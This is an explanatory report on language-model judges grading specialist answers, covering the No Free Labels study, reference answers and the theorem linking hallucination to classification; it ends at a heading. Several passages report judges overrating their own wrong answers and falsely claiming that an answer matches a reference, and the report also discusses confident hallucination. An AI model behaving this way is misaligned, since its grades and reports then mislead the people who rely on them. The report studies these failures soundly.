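# Language-model judges in domains they do not know, and how their errors relate to hallucination

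## What a language-model judge does

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades another system's answers. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread because the older ways of grading free-form text had serious drawbacks. Experts grade well, but they are slow and expensive. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a text someone wrote in advance. Gu, Jiang and colleagues point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) that these counts often miss what matters in a story or a set of instructions. A judge reads the whole answer, costs little to run and gives reasons for its grade.

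Grading often requires knowledge of the subject. Grading answers on lease accounting or drug doses requires knowledge of accounting or pharmacology, which the model may lack. It will normally return a verdict anyway, because the prompt requires one. This failure is closely related to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods.

### Question, candidate, judge and verdict

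The model being tested, called the candidate, answers a question, often from a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). A program pastes the question and answer into a prompt for the judge, with instructions on what to look for, and reads the verdict from the judge's reply. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes this more formally as a function that takes the type of grading, the criteria, the item to grade and, optionally, a reference, and returns a result, an explanation and feedback for improving the item.

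The exact wording of the prompt matters. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) print the prompts from their study of judges in business and finance. In the basic prompt, they ask the judge to be impartial, identify mistakes, explain itself and then rule the answer correct or incorrect in a fixed format. The judge has no third option, but the human experts who graded the same answers could click a button marked "Not sure".

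That prompt is an example of single grading, in which the judge sees one answer and calls it correct or incorrect. Many judges give a score instead, often from 1 to 10. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Single grading can miss small differences between answers. Pairwise grading requires many more comparisons as candidates are added, since ten candidates already make 45 pairs. Many judges also favour whichever answer comes first, so careful users run each pair twice with the order swapped. The two formats can also give contradictory results. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, and then fail to prefer the first when it sees them side by side. On questions of fact, a pairwise judge can also pick a false answer as the winner because both answers are false.

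A judge may also receive a reference answer to grade against. It then mostly has to compare two texts, instead of working out for itself whether the answer is right. An error in the reference can therefore lead to a wrong grade. MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark of chat questions, includes a question about the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (-1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference, which the model GPT-4 had written, contained a sign error and gave the area as 0. The correct area is 3, so a judge that followed this reference would fail every candidate that got the question right.

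Benchmarks such as MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and WildBench use judges to compare models. A company with a customer-service chatbot can run each new version through a few thousand stored questions and have a judge grade the replies before release. Developers also use judges in training, where the verdict serves as a reward and training adjusts the candidate towards answers that receive higher rewards. A wrong verdict on a benchmark distorts a score, but a wrong verdict in training can change the model.

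### Taste and correctness

Two sample questions from MT-Bench show how much the judge's task can vary. One gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2). The only right answer is 0 (32 − 18 − 14), so a judge that accepts any other number has made a mistake. The other asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. No single post is the right answer, but readers prefer some to others, and matching the choices of most readers is arguably all a judge can be asked to do.

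A question of taste can also involve a question of correctness, as when a travel post recommends a museum that does not exist. The distinction is still useful because only questions of correctness require the judge to have access to a particular fact.

The early case for language-model judges rested mainly on their agreement with human preferences. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, which range from role-play to mathematics. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choices 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to about 66% and 63% for the first question of each conversation, but GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another.

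This was good evidence that a judge can stand in for human preferences in general chat, but much weaker evidence that it can assess correctness. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that a preference vote mixes accuracy with relevance and creativity, and reported that judges fail at grading mathematics and reasoning when they do not know the correct answer. Human preference is still a common standard, however. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study of smaller judges that run on local machines, describes it as an important reference for validating automated graders.

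### A question with a fact behind it

Krumdick and colleagues built a benchmark called BFF-Bench from questions that financial professionals wrote. One of these questions shows what a judge may need to know. On 1 April 2023 a businesswoman, Abigail, leases telephones for her sales staff for two years. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025. The task is to work out how the lease affects her financial statements for the year to 31 December 2023.

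The experts' answer spreads the cost evenly over the lease:

- The payments total $21,000 over two years, or $10,500 a year.
- Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense is $10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875.
- Abigail has paid only $3,000 of that, so she records the remaining $4,875 as an accrued expense, a cost that she has incurred but not yet paid.

The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to know that this is the right arithmetic to do, because the accounting rules normally require something else. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases* ordinarily requires a lessee to record an asset (the right to use the leased item) and a liability (the present value of the payments still to come). The lessee then charges depreciation on the asset and interest on the liability.

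A lessee may skip the full treatment for short-term leases and for leases of low-value assets. The Australian standard-setter reprints both exemptions in AASB's *Recognition exemptions*. In either case, the lessee records the payments as an expense, normally in equal amounts over the lease term. Abigail's lease is too long for the first exemption, which covers leases of twelve months or less, but it qualifies for the second. The IASB, which wrote the standard, lists telephones among its examples of low-value items in *Leases of low-value assets (paras. BC98-BC104)*.

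A wrong answer, invented for this example, states that because the lease runs for more than twelve months, no exemption is available and Abigail must record an asset and a liability. It discounts the two later payments to about $16,735 at an assumed interest rate of 5%, then adds the initial $3,000 to get an asset of about $19,735. Nine months of depreciation (about $7,400) and interest (about $630) bring the total expense to about $8,030, which is within 2% of the correct figure.

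This answer would look good to most readers. It follows the standard's ordinary procedure, its calculations are sound, and the twelve-month limit it cites is real. But that limit applies only to short-term leases, and the answer wrongly applies it to the low-value exemption, which has no limit on length. A judge that does not know this can check every line of the calculation and find nothing wrong.

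An accountant might object that the exemption is a choice ("may elect") and that nothing in the question indicates Abigail made it. The objection has some force, but the previous question in the conversation is about the simplified treatment, and the lack of an interest rate also suggests that the examiner does not want the full treatment. An answer that openly chose the full treatment would be hard to judge, but the invented answer is not, because it falsely claims that no exemption is available.

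A judge given the experts' answer as a reference could reject the wrong answer without knowing any accounting, because it would only have to check whether $8,030 matches $7,875.

### Hallucination and stored knowledge

The sentence about the twelve-month limit would be a hallucination if a language model had written it. In this report, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model. This definition follows *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which describes hallucinations as "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses the word more broadly, to include fluent content that external evidence does not support, which could include true statements. The narrower sense fits grading better because a verdict on correctness depends on whether the statement is true.

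Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each was an ordinary date, so a judge would need to know the birthday or be able to look it up to tell that the answer was false.

Other hallucinations are easier to catch. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, and a judge could in principle catch it by counting letters. The false birthday is extrinsic, meaning it contradicts the training data or the outside world. Extrinsic hallucinations are the main concern in specialist fields.

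A judge without a reference, documents or a search tool can only use its stored knowledge, meaning what it can recall from training, to catch a hallucination. The technical literature often calls this "parametric knowledge", after the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Li and colleagues list missing domain knowledge as the main drawback of grading without a reference. The judge is itself a language model, so its explanation of a verdict can contain hallucinations, just as the candidate's answer can.

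### Measuring a judge against experts

The usual way to test a judge on questions of correctness is to compare its verdicts with expert labels, which are verdicts on the same answers from people qualified in the field. Expert labels are the best standard available, but they are not perfect. Krumdick and colleagues collected three labels per answer and set aside 14% of the answers as ambiguous. Several statistics describe how far a judge's verdicts differ from expert labels.

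In a hypothetical example, a judge grades 100 answers, of which experts call 60 correct and 40 wrong. The judge passes 80 answers, and experts call 55 of those correct.

| Invented judge | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The simplest statistic is raw agreement. The judge and the experts agree on 55 correct answers and 15 wrong ones out of 100, so agreement is 70%. That is only 10 points above the 60% a judge would reach on the same set by passing every answer without reading it.

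Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement to expect by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. To find p_e, suppose the judge still passed 80% of answers but chose them at random. It and the experts would both mark 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of answers "correct" and 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% "wrong", so p_e is 0.56. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.32. For comparison, GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench, where two random judges would agree half the time, gives a kappa of about 0.70.

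Kappa shows that the invented judge is weak, but not whether it tends to pass wrong answers or fail correct ones. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, is 25 of 40, or 62.5%. The false negative rate, the share of correct answers that it fails, is 5 of 60, or about 8%. Agreement with the experts is still 70% because most of the answers are correct and the judge passes nearly all of those. The judge also passes so many wrong answers that it gives the candidate a score of 80%, where the experts would give 60%.

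A second judge could reach the same 70% agreement with the opposite fault. If it passed only 30 answers, all of them correct, it would agree with the experts on those 30 and on all 40 wrong ones. Its false positive rate would be zero, but it would reject half of the correct answers, a false negative rate of 50%. A firm that screens accounting advice before clients see it would probably still prefer the second judge.

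## Why a judge misgrades questions it cannot answer

The invented judge in the last section passed 25 of 40 wrong answers. Those mistakes are probably more common on questions the judge cannot answer itself. Without its own answer to compare with the candidate's, it has to grade from the candidate's text alone, and a wrong answer in a specialist field often reads well.

### How a judge reaches a verdict without a reference

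Without a reference, the judge has to recall or work out the right answer, compare the candidate's answer with it, and decide whether any difference matters. To grade the answer about Abigail's lease, it would have to recall the exemption for low-value assets, calculate an expense of $7,875, and recognise that $8,030 comes from a different accounting treatment and not from rounding.

Judges often work in this order even though a typical prompt does not require it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade solutions to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, without reference answers. In their written explanations, the judges tended to produce their own solution and compare the candidate's solution with it.

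If the judge's own solution is wrong, the judge will reject correct answers. Zhou and colleagues ranked the problems by how often the 15 models solved them, and found that judges accepted fewer correct solutions as the problems got harder. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. This figure is approximate because another language model did the counting, and it leaves more than half of those rejections unexplained.

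A wrong solution can also lead the judge to pass a wrong answer if the candidate made the same mistake, and language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each judge tested overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it agreed with them.

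When the judge can't reach an answer it can rely on, it has to go by how the candidate's answer reads, which works only if the mistake is visible in the text. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the share of wrong solutions that judges caught depended heavily on which model had written the solution, but showed no clear relation to the difficulty of the problem. The judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves and make obvious slips, while strong models tend to make one mistake early and reason consistently from it, as in the wrong answer about the lease.

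The invented judge can show what this does to the statistics. Suppose it can answer the questions behind 60 of its 100 answers, and not those behind the other 40. Its totals would be consistent with this split:

| Invented judge | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can answer the question | 43 of 45 | 5 of 15 | 88% | 0.67 |
| Cannot answer the question | 12 of 15 | 20 of 25 | 42.5% | 0 |
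| All answers | 55 of 60 | 25 of 40 | 70% | 0.32 |

On the questions it cannot answer, the judge passes 80% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts do not help distinguish between them. The overall kappa of 0.32 combines these questions with the ones the judge can answer, so it does not accurately measure the judge's grading on either group.

### The test in *No Free Labels*

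*No Free Labels* (March 2025, revised April 2026) tests whether real judges split in this way. Krumdick and colleagues used the 160 finance questions of BFF-Bench, each of which took about an hour to create and has a human-written reference answer that was checked at least twice. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after correcting the 15 reference answers they found wrong or inconsistent.

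Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. After dropping those with ambiguous expert labels, the researchers had 1,036 answers for single grading and 604 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, for pairwise grading. They published these labels as a dataset called VERDICTS.

Five of the six models then served as judges. Each judge graded with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. Each verdict was the majority of five runs. The researchers split the results by whether the judge's own answer was right. The table gives the kappas for GPT-4o and for a much smaller judge, Qwen 2.5 7B.

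| Judge and format | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pairwise | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, pairwise | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, single | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, single | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pairwise | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pairwise | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
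| Qwen 2.5 7B, single | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, single | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The pairwise figures can be converted to percentages of correct choices because random guessing would be right half the time. Without a reference, GPT-4o chose correctly in about 89% of pairs when it had answered the question correctly and in about 65% when it had not. With a human reference, the second figure rose to more than 91%. Phi 4, a mid-sized model from Microsoft, had a kappa of −0.08 on the questions it got wrong, which is slightly worse than random guessing.

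In single grading with a human reference, GPT-4o has a higher kappa on the questions it got wrong (0.81) than on those it got right (0.59), probably because of how kappa is calculated rather than better grading. Where GPT-4o answers correctly, most other candidates probably do too, so chance agreement is high and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Comparing figures within a row is safer, because the questions and answers stay the same and only the reference changes.

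The group of questions that GPT-4o got wrong is also small. In the 2025 version of the paper, experts rated its own answer correct on 139 of the 200 questions, which leaves at most 61. The margins of error are therefore wide, at ±0.09 on the pairwise 0.30 and ±0.14 on the single-grading 0.16, but the rise to 0.83 with a human reference is far outside them. A repeat of the single-grading test with a second set of prompts showed much the same pattern.

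Giving the judge a correct reference helped more than using a better judge. In single grading over all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own answers as references.

### Why its own answer makes a poor reference

A judge that writes its own reference gains a fixed answer to compare with, which helps if the answer is right, but it gains no new knowledge. With a self-written reference, GPT-4o's pairwise kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on the questions it had answered correctly. On the others it fell from 0.30 to 0.16, although the margins of error for those two figures overlap.

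The fall probably occurs because a reference changes the judge's task. Without one, a judge might start with the wrong idea about a lease but revise it after reading one candidate's explanation of the exemption. In the prompts they print for grading with a reference, Krumdick and colleagues tell the judge that the reference is always correct. If the reference is the judge's own wrong answer, a judge that accepts this will have little reason to follow the candidate's argument, and will favour whichever answer looks more like the reference.

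An overall score can hide worse grading on the questions a judge cannot answer. F1 combines the share of passed answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge passes. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references in pairwise grading, its overall F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.86, but its F1 on the questions it had got wrong fell from 0.62 to 0.54. Someone who looked only at the overall score would adopt the method and make grading worse on the questions where it was already weakest.

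Having a judge write its own reference answer therefore helps only if the judge can answer enough of the questions. In Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise test, GPT-4o's own reference raised agreement by about 4 percentage points on questions GPT-4o answered correctly and lowered it by about 7 on those it got wrong. At those rates, the gain outweighs the loss only if the judge can answer more than about 64% of the questions. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar threshold on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Self-written references helped judges whose own accuracy on that set was above about 50%. The researchers warn that the threshold will differ on other datasets.

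Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges references they knew were wrong, such as one that swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts. The judges rarely passed wrong answers but often failed correct ones for disagreeing with the bad reference. An unrelated reference did not have this effect, and was sometimes less harmful than a slightly wrong one. GPT-4o occasionally overruled a wrong reference, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) documents similar behaviour in other judges. References written by GPT-4o and verified by people worked nearly as well as human-written ones, so the benefit seems to come from the reference's correctness, not its author or style.

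The same study measured self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. On average, judges passed wrong answers more often when they had written them. The difference was largest when judges had no reference answer or used one they had written, and a human-written reference reduced it.

A model that gets a question wrong as a candidate is likely to get it wrong again as a judge, and so to mark its own wrong answer correct. On questions of correctness, this explains much of self-preference more simply than the common account, a preference for familiar style. Style may still play some part, because a smaller difference remained even when the judge had human references.

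### Whether missing knowledge is the cause

Judges misgrade more often on questions they cannot answer, but that inability may not be the cause. The questions GPT-4o gets wrong might be hard for anyone to grade, perhaps because the answers are long or the errors subtle.

The results with human references are the best evidence against this. The questions, answers and judge stayed the same, but adding a human reference raised GPT-4o's pairwise kappa from 0.30 to 0.83 on the questions it had got wrong. If the answers had simply been difficult to assess, the reference should have helped much less. It also reduced the difference in kappa between the two groups of questions from 0.48 to 0.09 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.01 for Llama 3.3 70B.

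Yi 1.5 34B was an exception. Human references raised its kappa in both groups, but the difference between the groups stayed at about 0.2. A weak judge can fail to compare the candidate with the reference correctly even when the reference is right. The same failure appeared in the test with wrong references, where some judges claimed that the reference and the candidate agreed when they did not.

The experts who labelled the answers saw the same human reference as the judge and were told to grade as if it were correct. Some of the improved agreement may therefore come from the judge and the experts using the same answer key, whether or not the key was right.

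One question printed in the paper shows how this could happen. It asks for the loan-to-value ratio of a $183.16 million class of securities backed by collateral appraised at $550.75 million. The reference answer is about 34.5%, calculated by dividing by the appraised value minus the $20.35 million that the sponsor must retain. The usual calculation divides by the full appraised value, which gives 33.3%. The reference answer may follow the right convention for this kind of security, but an expert who thought otherwise would still have had to fail an answer of 33.3%. A judge given the reference answer would fail it too, and the study would count the judge and the expert as agreeing.

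This probably inflates the 0.83 somewhat but is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts rose by about 26 percentage points, so to explain all of it, the key would have to be wrong or disputable for roughly a quarter of the pairs. A cleaner test would use labels from experts who had not seen the reference.

Lin and colleagues raise a different, statistical objection. They tested eleven judges, including some 2025 models, on single grading and at first found the same split. On MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Medium 3 had an F1 of 89% on questions it could answer and 38% on questions it could not. But the weaker models whose answers it graded also do worse on hard questions, and a lenient judge gets a good score wherever most of the answers are right. Most judges are too lenient. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers that the eleven judges passed was 11 to 22 percentage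 points higher than the share that were correct.

The objection is sound. Suppose the invented judge had the same error rates in both groups, passing 92% of correct answers and 62.5% of wrong ones. Its F1 would still be 0.86 on the 60 answers in the first group and 0.62 on the 40 in the second, only because the first group contains a higher share of correct answers.

To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. G records whether the judge answers the question correctly, J whether it grades the candidate correctly, and A whether the candidate's answer is correct. The partial correlation measures how far G and J go together once A is held fixed:

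r(GJ given A) = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √[(1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²)]

A value of 0 would mean no remaining relationship, and 1 a perfect one. The value was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to answer.

That conclusion seems too strong. In the split table for the invented judge, r_GJ is 0.49, r_GA is 0.375 and r_JA is 0.58, so the partial correlation is only 0.36, yet this judge's verdicts are useless on every question it cannot answer. The partial correlation is low because a lenient judge passes most correct answers whether or not it knows the subject. Its knowledge matters mainly on wrong answers, and the statistic averages over both kinds. On MMLU-Pro, all eleven judges had values between 0.13 and 0.29, which is compatible with knowledge having a substantial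 effect.

Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise results also avoid the problem. Every pair contains exactly one correct answer, and the judge has to choose one of the two answers, so leniency cannot help it.

Lin and colleagues show that a judge can know the answer to a question and still misgrade it. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% as judges on MMLU-Pro questions that they had answered correctly and the candidate had not. A judge may give the right answer when asked directly and still accept a candidate's wrong one.

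A judge may be unable to answer a question for two reasons. It may lack the knowledge, such as that telephones count as low-value assets, or it may know every relevant rule and make a mistake in the working, as GPT-4 did with the triangle. BFF-Bench, the dataset from Krumdick and colleagues, contains questions of both sorts. One, on the difference between a provision and a contingent liability, mostly tests knowledge, while another, on the yield to maturity of two bonds, is mostly calculation.

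The study sorts questions by whether the judge's own answer was wrong but does not record why it was wrong. The human references contain both the relevant facts and the worked solution, so the improvement they bring does not show which of the two the judge lacked. An experiment could separate them by giving the judge the accounting rule without the solution. If its verdicts improved as much as they do with a full reference, the missing fact would have been the problem. For now, the evidence supports the claim that judges fail because they lack the right answer more strongly than the claim that they fail because they lack domain knowledge.

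### The argument that checking is easier than answering

A judge might be able to grade answers to a question it could not answer itself. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone with a calculator can check proposed factors by multiplying them. Similarly, a model that could not have found a proof might be able to follow it line by line and spot a false step.

There is some evidence from advanced mathematics that models can check solutions more accurately than they write them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) describes a test in which three models solved difficult problems and then graded each step of their own solutions, and their grades were compared with human labels. On nearly all problems, the models graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when writing the solutions.

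A model that approved every step without reading it would grade correctly exactly the steps that were right, so its two shares would be equal. The result therefore shows only that the models graded more accurately than they would have by approving everything. They may still have been unable to find the errors reliably.

The advantage of checking also depends on the kind of question. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that logic and mathematics problems are easier to verify than questions that require factual recall, and that filtering answers through a verifier improves results more on those problems. This makes sense because a judge can check a calculation by repeating its steps, which it can't do for a claimed birthday.

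Even with bare facts, though, a model may recognise an answer it could not have produced, much as a person may recognise a name they couldn't recall. The evidence is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which the model Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers than at producing them on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. In the paper's own experiments, models trained on made-up facts were better at checking, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts during training. If this carries over to real subjects, a judge might recognise facts it has only partly learned. But many facts in specialist fields may appear too rarely in training for a judge to recognise them.

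Many specialist questions require both kinds of checking. The wrong answer about Abigail's lease contains easily checked arithmetic and a false claim about the exemption that is harder to check. Because the arithmetic is correct, the false claim may be more convincing.

Checking solutions has limits in mathematics too. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on correct and wrong solutions) levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. On hard knowledge questions, balanced accuracy barely improved with the judge's ability. A stronger judge is therefore a good remedy for moderately difficult questions, but is much less certain to help with questions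 at the edge of what current models can do.

### Judges from 2024 to 2026

Researchers had noticed the problem before *No Free Labels*. *JudgeBench* (2024), by Sijun Tan and colleagues, was an early benchmark for testing judges on correctness instead of human preference. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it contains 350 difficult pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is objectively better, and the judge sees the pair in both orders. GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing. Reward models, which developers train specifically to score answers, were right 59% to 64% of the time.

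All five judges in *No Free Labels* are also models from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges are considerably better at some kinds of checking. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports results on Hard2Verify's mathematics problems, where the judge has to find faulty steps. GPT-5.4 had a balanced F1 of 83.9 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 69.5. Opus 4.6 was usually right when it reported an error, but it missed more than a third of the actual errors. These scores are not comparable with those on JudgeBench, and they do not separate problems the judge could solve from those it could not.

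*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) comes closer to repeating the split. The study had a model try to repair faulty answers, then separated the requests whose answers it could repair from those whose answers it could not. The model then chose between a repaired and an unrepaired answer, both written by a smaller model. The study concludes that models struggle to evaluate what they cannot improve. However, failing to repair an answer is not quite the same as failing to answer a question, and the comparison does not isolate specialist knowledge.

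No one appears to have repeated Krumdick and colleagues' experiment with the leading judges of 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. Newer models can answer more questions, which should leave fewer for them to misgrade. This would raise a judge's overall score even if it graded the questions it still cannot answer as poorly as before. The models being judged have also improved, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that these models' remaining errors will be harder to catch.

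## The statistical relation between judging and hallucination

A candidate has to produce a true answer, while a judge without a reference has to tell true answers from false ones. In their 2025 paper on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model produces false answers at least about twice as often as it makes mistakes in sorting true answers from false ones. This is the most precise argument so far that bad judging and hallucination share a cause. But the classifier in the proof differs from a working judge in several ways, so it is easy to read too much into the result.

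### The Is-It-Valid problem

The theorem is about base models, which have been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text of a very large collection. Further training, called post-training, turns a base model into a chatbot.

Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible responses to a prompt into valid ones and errors. If the prompt asks for a person's birthday in a fixed format, the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are errors. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Because real text does contain errors, real error rates should be higher than the theorem's lower bound.

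Is-It-Valid classification is the yes-or-no task of telling valid responses from errors. Half of the test items come from the training distribution, so they are all valid. The other half are errors picked at random, with every wrong response to a given prompt equally likely. Random guessing would be wrong half the time.

Any base model can do this task without further training, because it assigns a probability to every possible response. A response counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/K, where K is the smallest number of possible wrong responses to any prompt. For birthdays, K is 364, so the threshold is about 0.27%, the probability each wrong date would have if one were picked at random.

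### Theorem 1

The theorem relates the model's errors as a writer to its errors as a classifier:

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − k/K − δ

- Generation error is the probability that the base model responds with an error.
- Classification error is the share of the half-and-half mixture that the threshold rule gets wrong.
- k is the largest number of valid responses that any prompt has, so k/K is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
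- δ (delta) is the calibration term. It compares two totals for the responses above the threshold: the probability that the model gives them, and the share of the training distribution that they make up. δ is the difference between the two.

Calibration usually means how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. δ is a much weaker check, since it compares only two totals at a single threshold. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything shows why the theorem includes δ. This model never makes an error, although its threshold rule rejects every true date. Because it puts all its probability on a response that may be rare in the training text, δ can be close to 1, and an error rate of zero is then consistent with the theorem.

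Pretraining tends to make δ small. It minimises a loss that falls as the model gives higher probability to real text. If the model's total probability above the threshold were too high or too low, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the loss, so a model that has reached a minimum should have no such gap. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

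The proof considers the two mistakes the threshold rule can make. The first is accepting an error, which happens when the model gives that error a probability above 1/K. In the mixture, errors share half the weight equally, so each error makes up at most 1/(2K) of the items for its prompt. The model therefore produces an accepted error at least twice as often as it appears in the mixture, which is one source of the factor of 2.

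The rule may also reject a valid response because the model gives it too little probability. Valid responses are half of the mixture, so if such mistakes affect 10% of the mixture, 20% of the training distribution must lie below the threshold. With δ at zero, the model also places 20% of its own probability below the threshold. Very little of this can go to valid responses, because each prompt has at most k of them and each gets at most 1/K, which gives the k/K term. The rest of that 20% goes to errors.

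### Birthdays and facts that appear once

For birthdays, k/K is 2/364, or about 0.0055. If the classification error is 0.20, the generation error is at least 0.40 − 0.0055 − δ, or about 0.39 − δ, where δ is the calibration term.

A hypothetical model shows how this could happen. Suppose the model has learned the birthdays of 60% of the people in the prompts and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the other 40%. Each of those dates gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all, including the true ones. The true dates of the unknown people are half of 40% of the mixture, so the classification error is 20%. When asked for these people's birthdays, the model gives a wrong date 364 times in 365, so its overall generation error is 39.9%. In this example δ is zero, and the generation error is only slightly above the theorem's minimum.

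The share of facts that a model has not learned is normally unknown, but Kalai and colleagues estimate it from the training data in Theorem 2 for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. The estimate uses the singleton rate, which is the number of prompts that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

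Counting the facts that appear only once in the training data gives an estimate of how much the model has not seen. The theorem allows for the model memorising every one of these facts. The idea behind the estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species that she has caught only once, there is roughly a one in five chance that her next butterfly will belong to a new species. In the same way, a singleton rate of 20% suggests that about 20% of further questions will be about people whose birthdays were not in the training data.

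For those people, nothing the model has learned depends on the true date. The proof imagines someone drawing the date at random after training has finished. Whatever the model's probabilities, the threshold rule is then wrong half the time on average, and Theorem 1 doubles that half. With a probability of at least 99%, the result for N training examples is:

generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

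The third term allows for chance in the training sample. It is about 0.015 for 100 million examples and 0.12 for a million. For ten thousand examples it is about 0.90, which leaves no guarantee. The theorem therefore proves little about a small set of facts, although a base model may be no more accurate on them. For large N, the estimate is close to the best that could be proved, because the paper describes a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate.

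Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had derived a related bound for a setting without prompts or "I don't know" responses. The newer proof shows that the earlier result is a special case of a general relation between generating and classifying.

Much specialist knowledge is less arbitrary than a birthday. The dates of obscure court cases may behave as Theorem 2 describes, but the expense for Abigail's lease follows from accounting rules that apply to every lease. Theorem 1 still covers the lease expense, because that theorem doesn't depend on whether the classifier fails because the model lacks a fact, is bad at the type of reasoning required, or for some other reason. Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" to poor reasoning, since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out and counts correctly.

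Theorem 1 also says little when there are few ways to be wrong. The question of whether the low-value exemption is available for Abigail's telephones has only one wrong answer, so k/K is at least 1 and the bound falls to zero or below. A separate theorem in the paper covers questions with exactly one right answer among C choices, and does not need a calibration term:

generation error ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × lowest possible classification error

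The last factor is the lowest classification error that any model of the same type could reach, at any threshold. For a yes-or-no question, the formula means that the model gives wrong answers at least as often as the best such classifier makes mistakes.

### What the theorem implies for a judge

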